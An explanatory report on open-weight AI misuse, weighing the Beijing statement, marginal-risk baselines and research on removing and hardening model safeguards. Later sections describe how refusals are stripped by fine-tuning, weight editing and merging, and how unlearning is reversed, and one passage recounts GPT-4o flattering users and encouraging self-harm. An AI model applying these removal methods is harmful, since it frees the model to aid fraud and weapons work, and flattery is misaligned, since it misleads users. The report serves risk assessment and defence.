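# Misuse of open-weight AI models and the case for international agreement on which risks come first

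## What open-weight models are and where the proposal comes from

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run on their own hardware and modify. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, OpenAI and others have released such models, and companies, universities and hobbyists build on them. People who want help with fraud, hacking or a weapon can download them too, and the developer cannot stop them once the files are public. Researchers and governments disagree about how much harm this adds and which kinds of misuse deserve attention first. In December 2024 a group of international experts met in Beijing and drew up a statement on the subject. Among other things, it calls for prioritizing risks that are both severe and likely, and for international consensus on dealing with "adversarial" risks.

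### What a download contains

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through a long chain of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for each word fragment that could come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training adjusts them gradually over trillions of word fragments. Everything the model does afterwards, such as translating a letter, writing code or declining to write malware, depends on their final values.

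OpenAI's two open-weight models of August 2025 give an idea of the scale. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger one has about 117 billion weights, takes up 61 gigabytes and fits on a single data-centre chip. The smaller takes up 13 gigabytes and runs on machines with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours of chip time; whoever downloads it gets the result for the price of the bandwidth. They can then run it without an internet connection, pass it on, or fine-tune it, meaning train the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning needs far less skill, money and computing power than building a model from nothing. (The very largest open-weight models are another matter, since merely running them takes serious hardware.)

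People often call these models "open source", usually incorrectly. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, reserves the term for AI systems that anyone may use, study, modify and share for any purpose. The developer must also publish the training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most well-known releases don't meet these conditions. Meta, for example, releases its Llama models under restrictive licence terms and without the training code. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models himself, classes Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM as open-weight, and research models such as OLMo and Pythia as open-source (Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*). The distinction matters much less for misuse than for reproducing scientific results, because someone can alter a model's behaviour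 with the weights alone.

A closed model, by contrast, stays on the computers of its developer or a licensed host. Customers use it through an app or send requests from their own programs, and receive answers but never the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment to which more than 100 experts contributed, distinguishes seven levels of access. One of the intermediate levels lets customers fine-tune a closed model while it remains on the developer's machines, as OpenAI has allowed with GPT-5.

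### Two layers of protection

Developers protect models with two kinds of safeguards. They build model-level safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse harmful requests. System-level safeguards surround the model, and only whoever runs the model can apply them. These include filters that scan requests and answers, monitoring for patterns of abuse, identity checks and account bans.

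Suppose a man asks a chatbot to write a text message that impersonates his neighbour's bank and asks for her password. A closed model will probably refuse. If he rewords the request until the model complies, a filter may still catch the answer, and if he keeps trying, the company can notice and close his account. If he instead downloads an open-weight model and runs it on his laptop, it will probably refuse too, because the refusals are trained into the weights. But no filter scans what he types, nobody keeps a log and there is no account to close, so he can keep rewording the request for as long as he likes. He can also fine-tune the refusals away or, much more easily, download an altered variant, a copy that someone else has already changed so that it no longer refuses.

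A model-level safeguard is therefore still in place when the model is released, but people may remove it afterwards. OpenAI warns in its model card that "determined attackers could fine-tune them to bypass safety refusals", and that the company could then neither add protections nor revoke access. It also tells businesses that they may have to rebuild the system-level protections that its own products have. Those protections would cover only the business's own service, not copies running elsewhere. Publishing a filter with the weights doesn't help much either, because a user who has the model can trivially switch the filter off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They also count thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Researchers use the term tamper resistance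 for how much further training or editing a model-level safeguard can withstand, and so far it is low.

Division of labour makes this worse. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, and ordinary users with few resources can then run it without doing the difficult part themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

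Safeguards on closed models can be defeated too. Users get around refusals with cleverly worded requests, and customers have fine-tuned safeguards away through the developer's own service. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) quotes a July 2026 reply in which Nvidia said the risks "are not unique to open systems". That is true, but the host of a closed model can screen the examples that customers send for fine-tuning and monitor how they use the model afterwards, while the developer of an open-weight model can do neither.

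### Why a release is final

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released four months later. People were downloading it more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If someone found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but could not make anyone install it, and people who wanted the faulty behavior would have reason to keep the old file.

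Hosting sites can delete a model, which stops many casual users, but determined ones will find a copy that someone stored or posted elsewhere. Some releases never depended on a hosting site. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department agency NTIA, gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral published through BitTorrent. BitTorrent users pass pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central server to shut down.

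A developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are out, which is an argument for going slowly. In a staged release, vetted users get access first, and the developer publishes the weights later or not at all. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model this way in 2026. Security partners tested the model in controlled settings, Z.AI then offered wider access through its own service, and it published the weights only after the safety evaluations. Z.AI co-wrote that account and so is describing its own conduct, but the account does show that a leading open-weight company considered the delay worthwhile.

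An irreversible release matters more when the model is more capable, and open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Both claims can be true, because a model can match another on general tests and still trail it at hacking. A dangerous ability found in a closed model today may well be available for download within about a year.

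### What openness is good for

In a July 2026 position paper, even Anthropic, the most prominent sceptic among the large developers, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says it has never advocated a ban.

Research benefits most clearly from open weights. Some work on how models function internally requires the weights, and outsiders who have them can check a developer's claims. The release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 let independent safety researchers study a model close to the frontier. Open weights also help with privacy, because a hospital or a bank can run a model on its own premises without sending patient or customer data to a third party. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but a small firm or a university in a poor country can start from a finished open-weight model and adapt it to local needs that a large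 company might never address, such as a minority language or local conventions for medical notes.

Openness also spreads power. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter that Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI also signed, warns against leaving critical technology "in the hands of a few providers". *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, makes a more political version of the argument, presenting such models as indispensable to activists who oppose authoritarian governments.

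The disputed benefit of open weights is defence. The letter's signatories concede that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength that they can inspect and run themselves. Amodei, who wrote Anthropic's paper, thinks it at least as likely that broad access helps attackers more. In biology, for example, he fears that an attacker with a capable enough model could quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences take years. Neither text contains measurements that would settle this. Both sides also have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

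### The December 2024 statement

The workshop took place on 10 and 11 December 2024 at Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank in Washington, led the discussion, worked out a text with the participants and published it as *Enhancing International Collaboration To Improve Open-Source AI Safety and Security*.

Its director argued in the press release that countries competing over AI need not compete over the foundations of AI safety, and that open models offer "a key opportunity for countries to cooperate" because they are already public (Castro (2024), in *Statement on Enhancing International Collaboration on Open-Source AI Safety*). Open models are a sensible place to begin because an American and a Chinese laboratory can test the same downloaded model without revealing any secrets to each other.

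They had few official places to do so. Weeks earlier the United States had launched an International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. NIST, the US standards agency, listed ten initial members, including Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, but not China. (The British and American bodies are now called the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.) This helps explain much of the statement. Half of its eighteen items are listed under collaboration and inclusivity, and they include admitting countries without a safety institute to international forums and holding conferences where researchers can easily get visas.

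The item on priorities reads in full: "Prioritize high-impact, high-likelihood risks and promote international consensus on addressing adversarial risks." It asks for a ranking of risks and for international consensus on addressing one class of them, but it does not explicitly ask countries to agree on the ranking. The proposal that countries should agree on which misuses to tackle first comes from combining the two requests, which is a natural reading. The drafters also did not define "adversarial". In machine-learning research the word often describes attacks on a model, such as inputs designed to fool it. In a statement about the spread of open models, it more plausibly means the deliberate use of a model to harm others, as opposed to accidents or models acting on their own. The drafters can hardly have meant "open-source" in the strict sense, which would exclude DeepSeek and Llama.

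A group of experts, meeting in China with an American think tank, developed the ideas in the statement, and the think tank published them. Outsiders cannot name anyone who endorsed it. The text is unsigned, and the workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, so no one may reveal the participants or their employers without permission. According to a closing note, participants "may not agree with some or all parts of the statement". Peking University hosted the meeting, but that does not mean the university, let alone the Chinese government, supports each item. The sentence on priorities therefore has little authority behind it and has to be judged on its merits.

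Some of the neighbouring items would have to work before anyone could act on the proposal. The drafters want common rules for reporting AI safety incidents across countries, because without such records, estimates of how likely a given misuse is are largely guesswork. They want tests of open models that governments can trust "even between countries with strained relations", because a government is unlikely to reorder its priorities over a rival's result that it can't verify. They also ask researchers to concentrate on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools and models make possible. One way to estimate this is to measure uplift, or how much better a person does at a task with the model than without it. In another item, the drafters acknowledge that countries understand words such as "safety" and "security" differently, so two delegations could agree to the same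 text but interpret it differently.

The statement does not list the risks or give a method for ranking them. It names impact and likelihood as criteria but does not explain how to combine them. For example, fraudulent messages are nearly certain, but most individual losses are limited, while an engineered pandemic may be very unlikely in any given year but could kill millions. If a risk must be high in both impact and likelihood, a government could argue that neither qualifies. If a very high score on one can make up for a low score on the other, both might qualify, and their order would depend on estimates that the statement does not provide. The closest thing to guidance is in the item on marginal risk, where the drafters refer researchers to "international scientific reports" without naming any.

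## How likelihood, severity and added risk are weighed

The Beijing statement's two criteria, impact (or severity) and likelihood, are usually multiplied together. Likelihood is how probable a harm is in a given period or, for common harms, how often it happens. Severity is how much damage it does each time. Their product is the expected harm, the average loss per year over a very long run of years. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting advanced AI systems into tiers by expected harm and fixing the precautions for each tier in advance.

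The numbers to be multiplied are hard to get. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which came out a month after the workshop, lists uncertainty about how severe and how likely the various harms are among the central problems of managing AI risk, because it makes them difficult to rank.

### A worked example

Criminals committed fraud long before anyone could download a language model, and most of today's fraud would happen without one. The harm that an open-weight model adds is therefore a difference between two products:

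> Added harm = (attempts × success rate × loss per success, with the open-weight model) − (attempts × success rate × loss per success, without it)

In this invented example, fraudsters make 100,000 attempts a year and take $10,000 each time they succeed. An open-weight model raises their success rate from 1.0% to 1.2%, so they succeed 1,200 times instead of 1,000. The added harm is 200 × $10,000, or $2 million a year.

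Suppose the same model raises the annual probability of a mass-casualty attack from 0.10% to 0.11%, and that such an attack would cost $1 trillion. (The annual probability replaces attempts times success rate in the calculation.) The increase is 0.01 percentage points, and 0.01% of $1 trillion is $100 million a year, fifty times the figure for fraud.

The rarer risk ranks first, and would for any rise above 0.0002 percentage points, because 0.0002% of $1 trillion is $2 million, the expected loss added by the more common risk. No study could detect a rise that small. Even the full rise from 0.10% to 0.11% means only one attack every 909 years instead of one every 1,000. The ranking therefore depends on a number that nobody can observe. Someone who sees a 98% chance that the model makes no difference to such attacks, and a 2% chance that it causes the 0.01-point rise, should rank the two risks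 as equal.

The ranking also depends on the formula's use of subtraction, which measures the absolute increase in risk. Comparing relative increases would put fraud first, because fraudsters' success rate rose by 20% and the probability of an attack by only 10%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates why absolute figures are the right ones: heart attacks kill so many people that a 5% rise would be a disaster, while a 5% rise in deaths from sharks would hardly show up in the statistics.

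A model can change the number of attempts as well as the success rate. If the invented fraudsters also made 10% more attempts because each one had become cheaper, the added harm would be $3.2 million, and an experiment that measured only the success rate would miss more than a third of it. The formula also needs a common unit for different kinds of harm. A fake nude picture of a schoolgirl may cost nobody any money, so it would rank near the bottom in dollars, which few people would accept. Any ranking by expected harm therefore involves a judgement about how to compare such injuries with financial losses and deaths.

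*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) attempts this kind of calculation with real data for nine types of cyberattack. For each type, it estimates the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the probability of success and the damage, both with and without AI. The estimates without AI are based on past incidents, threat reports and expert review. Nine security experts estimated AI's effect on one type of attack, and language models playing the part of experts estimated it for the other eight.

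In seven of the nine cases, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated harm. No single factor accounted for most of the increase. The experts disagreed much more about quantities (how many attackers, how many attempts, how much damage) than about probabilities of success. This is a problem because laboratory tests mostly inform the probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, which they published to help experts identify the specific numbers they disagree about. Their baseline is a world with little or no AI, so the results don't show how much risk an open-weight release adds when closed models already exist.

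### The marginal-risk framework and its first official use

In early 2024 people were arguing about whether models such as Llama 2 and Stable Diffusion were too dangerous to publish, and they often talked past each other. One side would show that a model could explain something dangerous, and the other would reply that the same explanation was on the internet. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, tried to sort this out with a framework for assessing marginal risk. "Marginal" here means additional; it does not mean small. They divided the assessment of any one type of misuse into six steps:

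1. Name the threat: who would attack, with what resources, and how.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical (spam filters, say) and legal.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add harm beyond what closed models, web search and older software already make possible, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to the new risk, perhaps with the same models.
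6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The second and third steps give the formula's product without the model, and the fourth gives the difference. The fifth covers how that difference can shrink once defenders react.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies, each on a different commonly cited misuse, and found six incomplete. A 2023 study of spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to one victim), for example, had not examined whether existing defences would stop the messages. The researchers concluded that the incomplete studies, taken alone, did not show that open-weight models had made society less safe, but stressed that the gaps did not make the studies wrong.

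Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases. They judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers had used other tools for this for years, defenders could use the models too, and the researchers knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open-weight model. They judged the added risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but anyone with an open-weight image generator can fine-tune it to depict a particular person and pass the fine-tuned model to people with no technical skill, who can run it on a laptop. Victims were already known, and plausible defences seemed hard to find.

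The low rating for software flaws depended on Kapoor and colleagues' stated assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. That was reasonable in early 2024. Since then, UK AISI has reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of July 2026 that two closed models showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it has ever observed. The method still works, but the assessment needs to be redone.

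In July 2024 NTIA applied the same idea to the question of what the government should do about powerful models with public weights, which President Biden had asked in an executive order (since revoked). NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. It had to be greater with public weights than with closed ones. It had to be greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models with fewer than roughly ten billion weights. And it had to come from future models, in addition to the risk from those already public. NTIA included the last condition because a restriction works best on weights that nobody has published yet. It added that the existence of unsafe open models does not make it wise to publish another one.

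NTIA concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor ruled them out for good. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, decide in advance which indicators and thresholds would call for action, and track how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. It also admitted that most research examines models that are already public, so evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after the dangerous model was out. This is a serious weakness because nobody can reverse a release, and monitoring closed models for early warning only partly addresses it.

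Later work has continued to compare the risks of open-weight models with those of existing technology. By January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* described a "high-level consensus" in favour of this comparison. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI gave it more weight than in earlier releases, because the company could not meaningfully intervene after release.

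Researchers have changed what they compare. Tse and colleagues want developers to assess both the released model and the most dangerous version that a well-resourced attacker could make from its weights. They also want the relevant tests repeated whenever the developer changes the training data, the tools the model can use or the form of release. Evidence is still scarce. Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations don't compare models systematically with a baseline, and Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

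### Likelihood first or severity first

People who would start with the most likely misuses have the better data. In the invented example, 200 extra frauds on top of 1,000 is far more than chance would explain, so an investigator could see the rise within a year. She would still have to show that the model caused it. If banks then delayed large transfers to new accounts, she could check whether losses fell, but no government can test a safeguard this way against an attack that has never happened.

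Common misuses are also already harming people. Several studies cited in the *International AI Safety Report* found that people created significantly more child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images because of the open release of image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In early experiments with 2023 chatbots, however, people obtained information about biological weapons at similar rates with AI and with the internet alone. On the evidence available in early 2025, a government that put pandemics first would have neglected a documented harm to address one that experiments had not found.

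But being easy to measure does not make a harm larger. In the example, a government that acted only on what it could detect would save $2 million and ignore $100 million. Likelihood alone is also a poor measure of what the model adds, since the most certain harms in the example are the 1,000 frauds that would happen without it. By the time anyone has counted the victims, an open-weight model cannot be recalled. Failed experiments with 2023 chatbots are also not evidence of what 2026 models can or cannot do.

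The case for giving severity extra weight is that societies handle most dangers by trial and error, which works poorly for an engineered pandemic. A bank that gets robbed can improve its locks, but the first engineered pandemic may kill millions, and the model that helped cause it would still be on people's hard drives afterwards. Expected harm understates this difference. The hypothetical $100 million is an average over centuries in which the model causes no attack and one year in which an attack costs a trillion. Households pay more for fire insurance than they lose to fires on average, because a fire could ruin them, and a government could reasonably do the same to guard against a catastrophe. Large AI developers reason similarly. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, says its members' safety frameworks typically cover a narrow set of risks that are both severe and irreversible.

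Severity is easy to inflate. Raising the invented loss from $1 trillion to $100 trillion cuts the rise in probability needed to outrank fraud to 0.000002 percentage points. A scenario could then top the list because somebody imagined it vividly, and no experiment could lower its rank.

A partial remedy is to ask what an attacker can't do today and whether the model would help with that. NTIA pointed out that knowing how to design a weapon may not be the main obstacle, because someone still has to produce the pathogen or chemical, which takes expertise and laboratory equipment. Researchers can test whether a model helps with a particular step, even though they can't measure the probability of an attack. If the model doesn't help with any of the hard steps, the scenario should move down the list, however many deaths it involves.

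With that condition attached, severity has the stronger claim on decisions before a release, because those are the ones that a developer cannot take back. Likelihood is the better guide for police, banks and websites, which can adjust their defences from month to month and see whether it works. Much of the dispute disappears once it is clear which decision the ranking is for, though not all of it, since both kinds of work compete for the same money and staff. (Whether rival states could accept any common ranking is a separate question.)

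### How risk builds up across releases

Even if developers estimate the added risk of every release correctly, the total risk could still reach a level that nobody would have chosen. In the earlier hypothetical of a mass-casualty attack, suppose that ten open-weight releases in a row each add 0.01 percentage points to the attack's annual probability. A regulator that approves any release adding less than 0.02 percentage points would approve all ten, although together they add 0.1.

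| Open-weight releases so far | Annual probability of an attack | Rise over the previous release | Rise over the world before any release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10% | | |
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.01 points | 0.01 points |
| 5 | 0.15% | 0.01 points | 0.05 points |
| 10 | 0.20% | 0.01 points | 0.10 points |

All ten pass, and the probability doubles. The expected harm rises from $1 billion to $2 billion a year, although the regulator never agreed to a large increase. Risk researchers call this the "boiling frog" problem, after the story of the frog that fails to notice the water heating up. The *International AI Safety Report* concludes that a company or regulator has to decide how much total risk is tolerable before assessing additions. For the same reason, Tse and colleagues propose that developers review their thresholds periodically.

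The table also shows how much the result depends on the baseline. The tenth model appears to add only as much risk as the first when it is compared with its predecessor, but ten times as much when it is compared with the world before any release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* defines a "pre-AI" baseline as one that leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming the technology of 2023, and a "post-AI" baseline as one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It found that large developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

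A post-AI baseline includes models already released, so each dangerous release makes the next one look safer. An eleventh model as dangerous as the tenth would seem to add no risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "a slippery slope" to make open-weight releases depend on comparisons with earlier ones. Since nobody can recall an open-weight model, it stays in the baseline permanently, and only better defences can reduce the risk.

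The post-AI baseline still has some merit, because withholding a model may protect nobody if an equally dangerous one is already on thousands of computers. NTIA's third condition follows this logic, and so do several companies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, referred explicitly or implicitly to competitors' models when weighing the risk of their own. OpenAI, for example, allowed itself to reduce its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones, as long as the reduction did not meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI announced it and stayed more protective than the rival.

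Williams and colleagues doubt that the overall risk would stay the same. For that to happen, criminals would have to know about the rival's more dangerous model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. The last condition is unlikely to hold, because one model may be good at a step where the other is weak. A company can also easily overestimate what a rival's model can do or underestimate its safeguards, especially if doing so saves money.

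A blunter objection is that marginal-risk reasoning excuses everyone at once. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* compares AI developers to a careless laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and rejects the idea that the laboratory should worry less because others are careless too. A commenter on the post describes three developers who are each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The first two already make a disaster 96% likely, so the third adds only 3.2 percentage points, although it is just as reckless as the others. Williams and colleagues make a similar point with asbestos. If a man works in five mines, and the dust from any two is enough to give him cancer, each owner can correctly say that its own mine made no difference, but some courts would still hold all of them liable.

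A pre-AI baseline avoids this but is unfair in a different way, since it attributes to the newest developer risk that earlier ones created. It also becomes harder to estimate every year, because nobody can observe what criminals would be doing in 2026 with the technology of 2023. It is sensible to report both the rise over existing models, which helps a developer judge what withholding a new model would achieve, and the rise over a fixed year, which shows whether the total risk is still tolerable. The developer is responsible for the first figure, but nobody has an obvious reason to track the second. Each company can honestly report that its own contribution was small, so a regulator or some other body that watches all of them has to track the total.

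## Experiments on removing safeguards and making them last

Estimates of the risk added by an open-weight release have to cover altered versions of the model, so researchers have tested how much effort it takes to remove safeguards and what the model can do afterwards. They found that removing safeguards takes very little effort. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start works better than training it to refuse, but so far researchers have shown this mainly for scientific knowledge in fairly small models.

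### Why refusals are easy to remove

A language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text. If the text includes virology papers, the model learns some virology. Refusal training comes later and is shorter. The developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or has people rate its answers, and adjusts the weights until it declines such requests. This changes how the model responds to questions about pathogens but hardly changes what it knows about them.

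*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured models' knowledge separately from their compliance with dangerous requests. It tested two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 (1 to 405 billion weights) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion). The knowledge test was a public multiple-choice exam on biology, chemistry and hacking, with questions that are harmless in themselves but related to weapons and attacks. The answer recorded was the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, so refusals could not affect the score. The compliance test used 1,111 openly dangerous questions, and an AI judge decided whether the model complied.

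The intact Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology questions. With the safeguards removed, models complied with up to 95%, and their exam scores barely changed. In one case, the safeguards were removed by fine-tuning on just 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers.

Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied the exam score by the compliance rate to get a rough measure of dangerous capability. A model that answers 80% of the exam correctly and complies with 5% of dangerous requests scores 0.04, and the same model at 90% compliance scores 0.72. The difference in score between the intact and the stripped model, which they call the safety gap, widened with model size in both families. Larger models knew more, with the smallest Llama answering about 55% of the biology exam correctly and the largest about 85%. Most intact models still scored near zero at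 every size, so testing only intact models would have missed almost all of the growth in dangerous capability.

The measure is crude. Guessing gets a quarter of a four-option exam right, so a model that knew nothing but complied with every request would still score 0.25. The researchers also point out that a model may answer dangerous questions less well than harmless exam questions, in which case the measure overstates the danger. But neither problem affects the basic finding that refusals disappeared without a loss of knowledge.

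### Further training, direct editing and merging

Further training, usually fine-tuning on examples of compliant answers, is the best-studied way to remove safeguards.

Direct editing requires no training. A model converts each request into long lists of numbers, and researchers reported in 2024 that refusals depend largely on one consistent pattern in those numbers. Someone can change the weights so that the pattern no longer forms. Dombrowski and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful examples typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while direct editing left it almost unchanged.

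Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them. People mostly do this to combine the models' strengths, but the merged model may refuse less than one of the originals. Casper and colleagues list merging among the changes known to weaken safeguards. They add that nobody has studied it as a deliberate attack on models built to resist tampering, so even a defence that survived every published fine-tuning test might fail against it.

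### How little it takes

Experiments in 2023 removed the refusals from chat models, including a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights. The broadest recent test is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which tried nine kinds of alteration on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, five of which had special defences. The researchers searched through 40 settings for each pairing of model and alteration, as a persistent attacker might. An automated judge then scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were.

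An attack counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general-knowledge exam. Without this condition, some attacks produced a model that complied with every request but had too little knowledge left to be of much help to someone misusing it. One model's exam score fell from 59% to 18%. Even with the condition, all 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack.

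Hossain and colleagues found that larger models were no safer in a smaller follow-up, where they fine-tuned two models on 64 harmful examples each. The 32-billion-weight model reached 0.86 and the 70-billion-weight model reached 0.93, both higher than their 8-billion-weight counterparts. Hardware and expertise are still practical obstacles for the largest models, which is why Tse and colleagues see their misuse as mainly a risk from well-resourced attackers. Dombrowski and colleagues could not remove the safeguards from the 405-billion-weight Llama with their own software on eight data-centre chips, and had to fine-tune a compressed version separately. This difficulty would inconvenience a criminal group much more than a state.

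Fine-tuning for harmless purposes weakens safeguards too. For the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 chat model, Hossain and colleagues measured an average harmfulness score of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after deliberate attacks. A company that adapts a model to its own paperwork could therefore publish one with weaker refusals without noticing, and a fraudster could then download it.

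### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a model's safeguards harder to remove than those produced by ordinary refusal training. The developer simulates attacks on the model while training it, and adjusts the weights so that each simulated attack achieves less. The aim is for any later training towards harmful behaviour to make slow progress. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) described its method as the first to hold up under the rigorous attacks it considered, and concluded that progress on the problem was possible.

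Hossain and colleagues later tested a model that those researchers had released. Its worst-case harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But even before any attack, its score on the general-knowledge exam had dropped from about 45% to 18%, mostly because it got more questions wrong and partly because it no longer followed the answer format. Few people would choose such a model, and a less capable model is less useful to attackers anyway.

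They also rebuilt seven defences of this general kind and applied each to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' exam scores to 7–9%, roughly the score from guessing when most questions have ten options. Even with those two defences, harmful attacks still raised the harmfulness score to 0.70 or more on average.

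### Unlearning

In unlearning, the developer trains a finished model to lose its knowledge of a hazardous subject. One common method trains the model to turn text about the subject into meaningless internal signals. Another, called circuit breaking, trains it to process such text in a way unrelated to how it did before. Both methods also train the model on ordinary text so that it keeps its other knowledge and abilities.

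In normal use, models that have undergone unlearning appear to lack the targeted knowledge, but *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse the unlearning. That is far too little text to teach a model a scientific field from scratch, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Unlearning seems to block access to it, much as refusal training does, though at a deeper level.

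Fine-tuning on harmless data can restore the hazardous knowledge removed from some unlearned models. In one experiment, circuit breaking quickly stopped working when researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text.

### Deep Ignorance

Since knowledge is so hard to remove from a model, a developer can try to keep the model from acquiring it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by a team from the research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford, tested this by filtering the training data. The team trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion word fragments. They trained one model on all of the text, and for the others they first removed documents that might teach hazardous biology.

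The filter had two stages. A program flagged documents that contained at least two technical terms from a list, such as "pathogen". A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then review the flagged documents and restore those it judged harmless. In the strict version, the team skipped the review and discarded everything flagged, about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. In the milder version, they used the review in the final phase, which reduced the share removed there to about 5%. Running the review model took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

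The team measured hazardous knowledge with the biology part of the exam that Dombrowski and colleagues had used, and found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right. The smallest Llama's 55% is therefore weaker evidence of its knowledge than it seems. The team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge or common sense.

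The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on up to 305 million word fragments of scientific text about the hazardous topics. This took about 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after a small batch of text. The filtered models resisted up to that point, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia did not bring the knowledge back either, which makes sense if the models never had it.

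Filtering failed when the team supplied the information. They generated 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and gave the models each question with its summary. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the team both supplied the text and fine-tuned the model.

O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can give a filtered model a search tool can also search without the model, so it may add little. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because human experts find better answers online than laypeople do, and a model that knows the subject might likewise search better than one that doesn't. They knew of no test of this in large models. If they are right, filtering still hinders an attacker somewhat even when the model has internet access.

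The experiment has other limits. The models were small, had no chat training and were weaker than other open-weight models of their size, and answering exam questions on related facts is very different from helping with a weapon. The team also tried feeding a model false information about biological threats, but this did not clearly improve on filtering and often increased the filtered models' exam scores. Filtering may also need careful execution, as Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, in which one version of filtering was ineffective.

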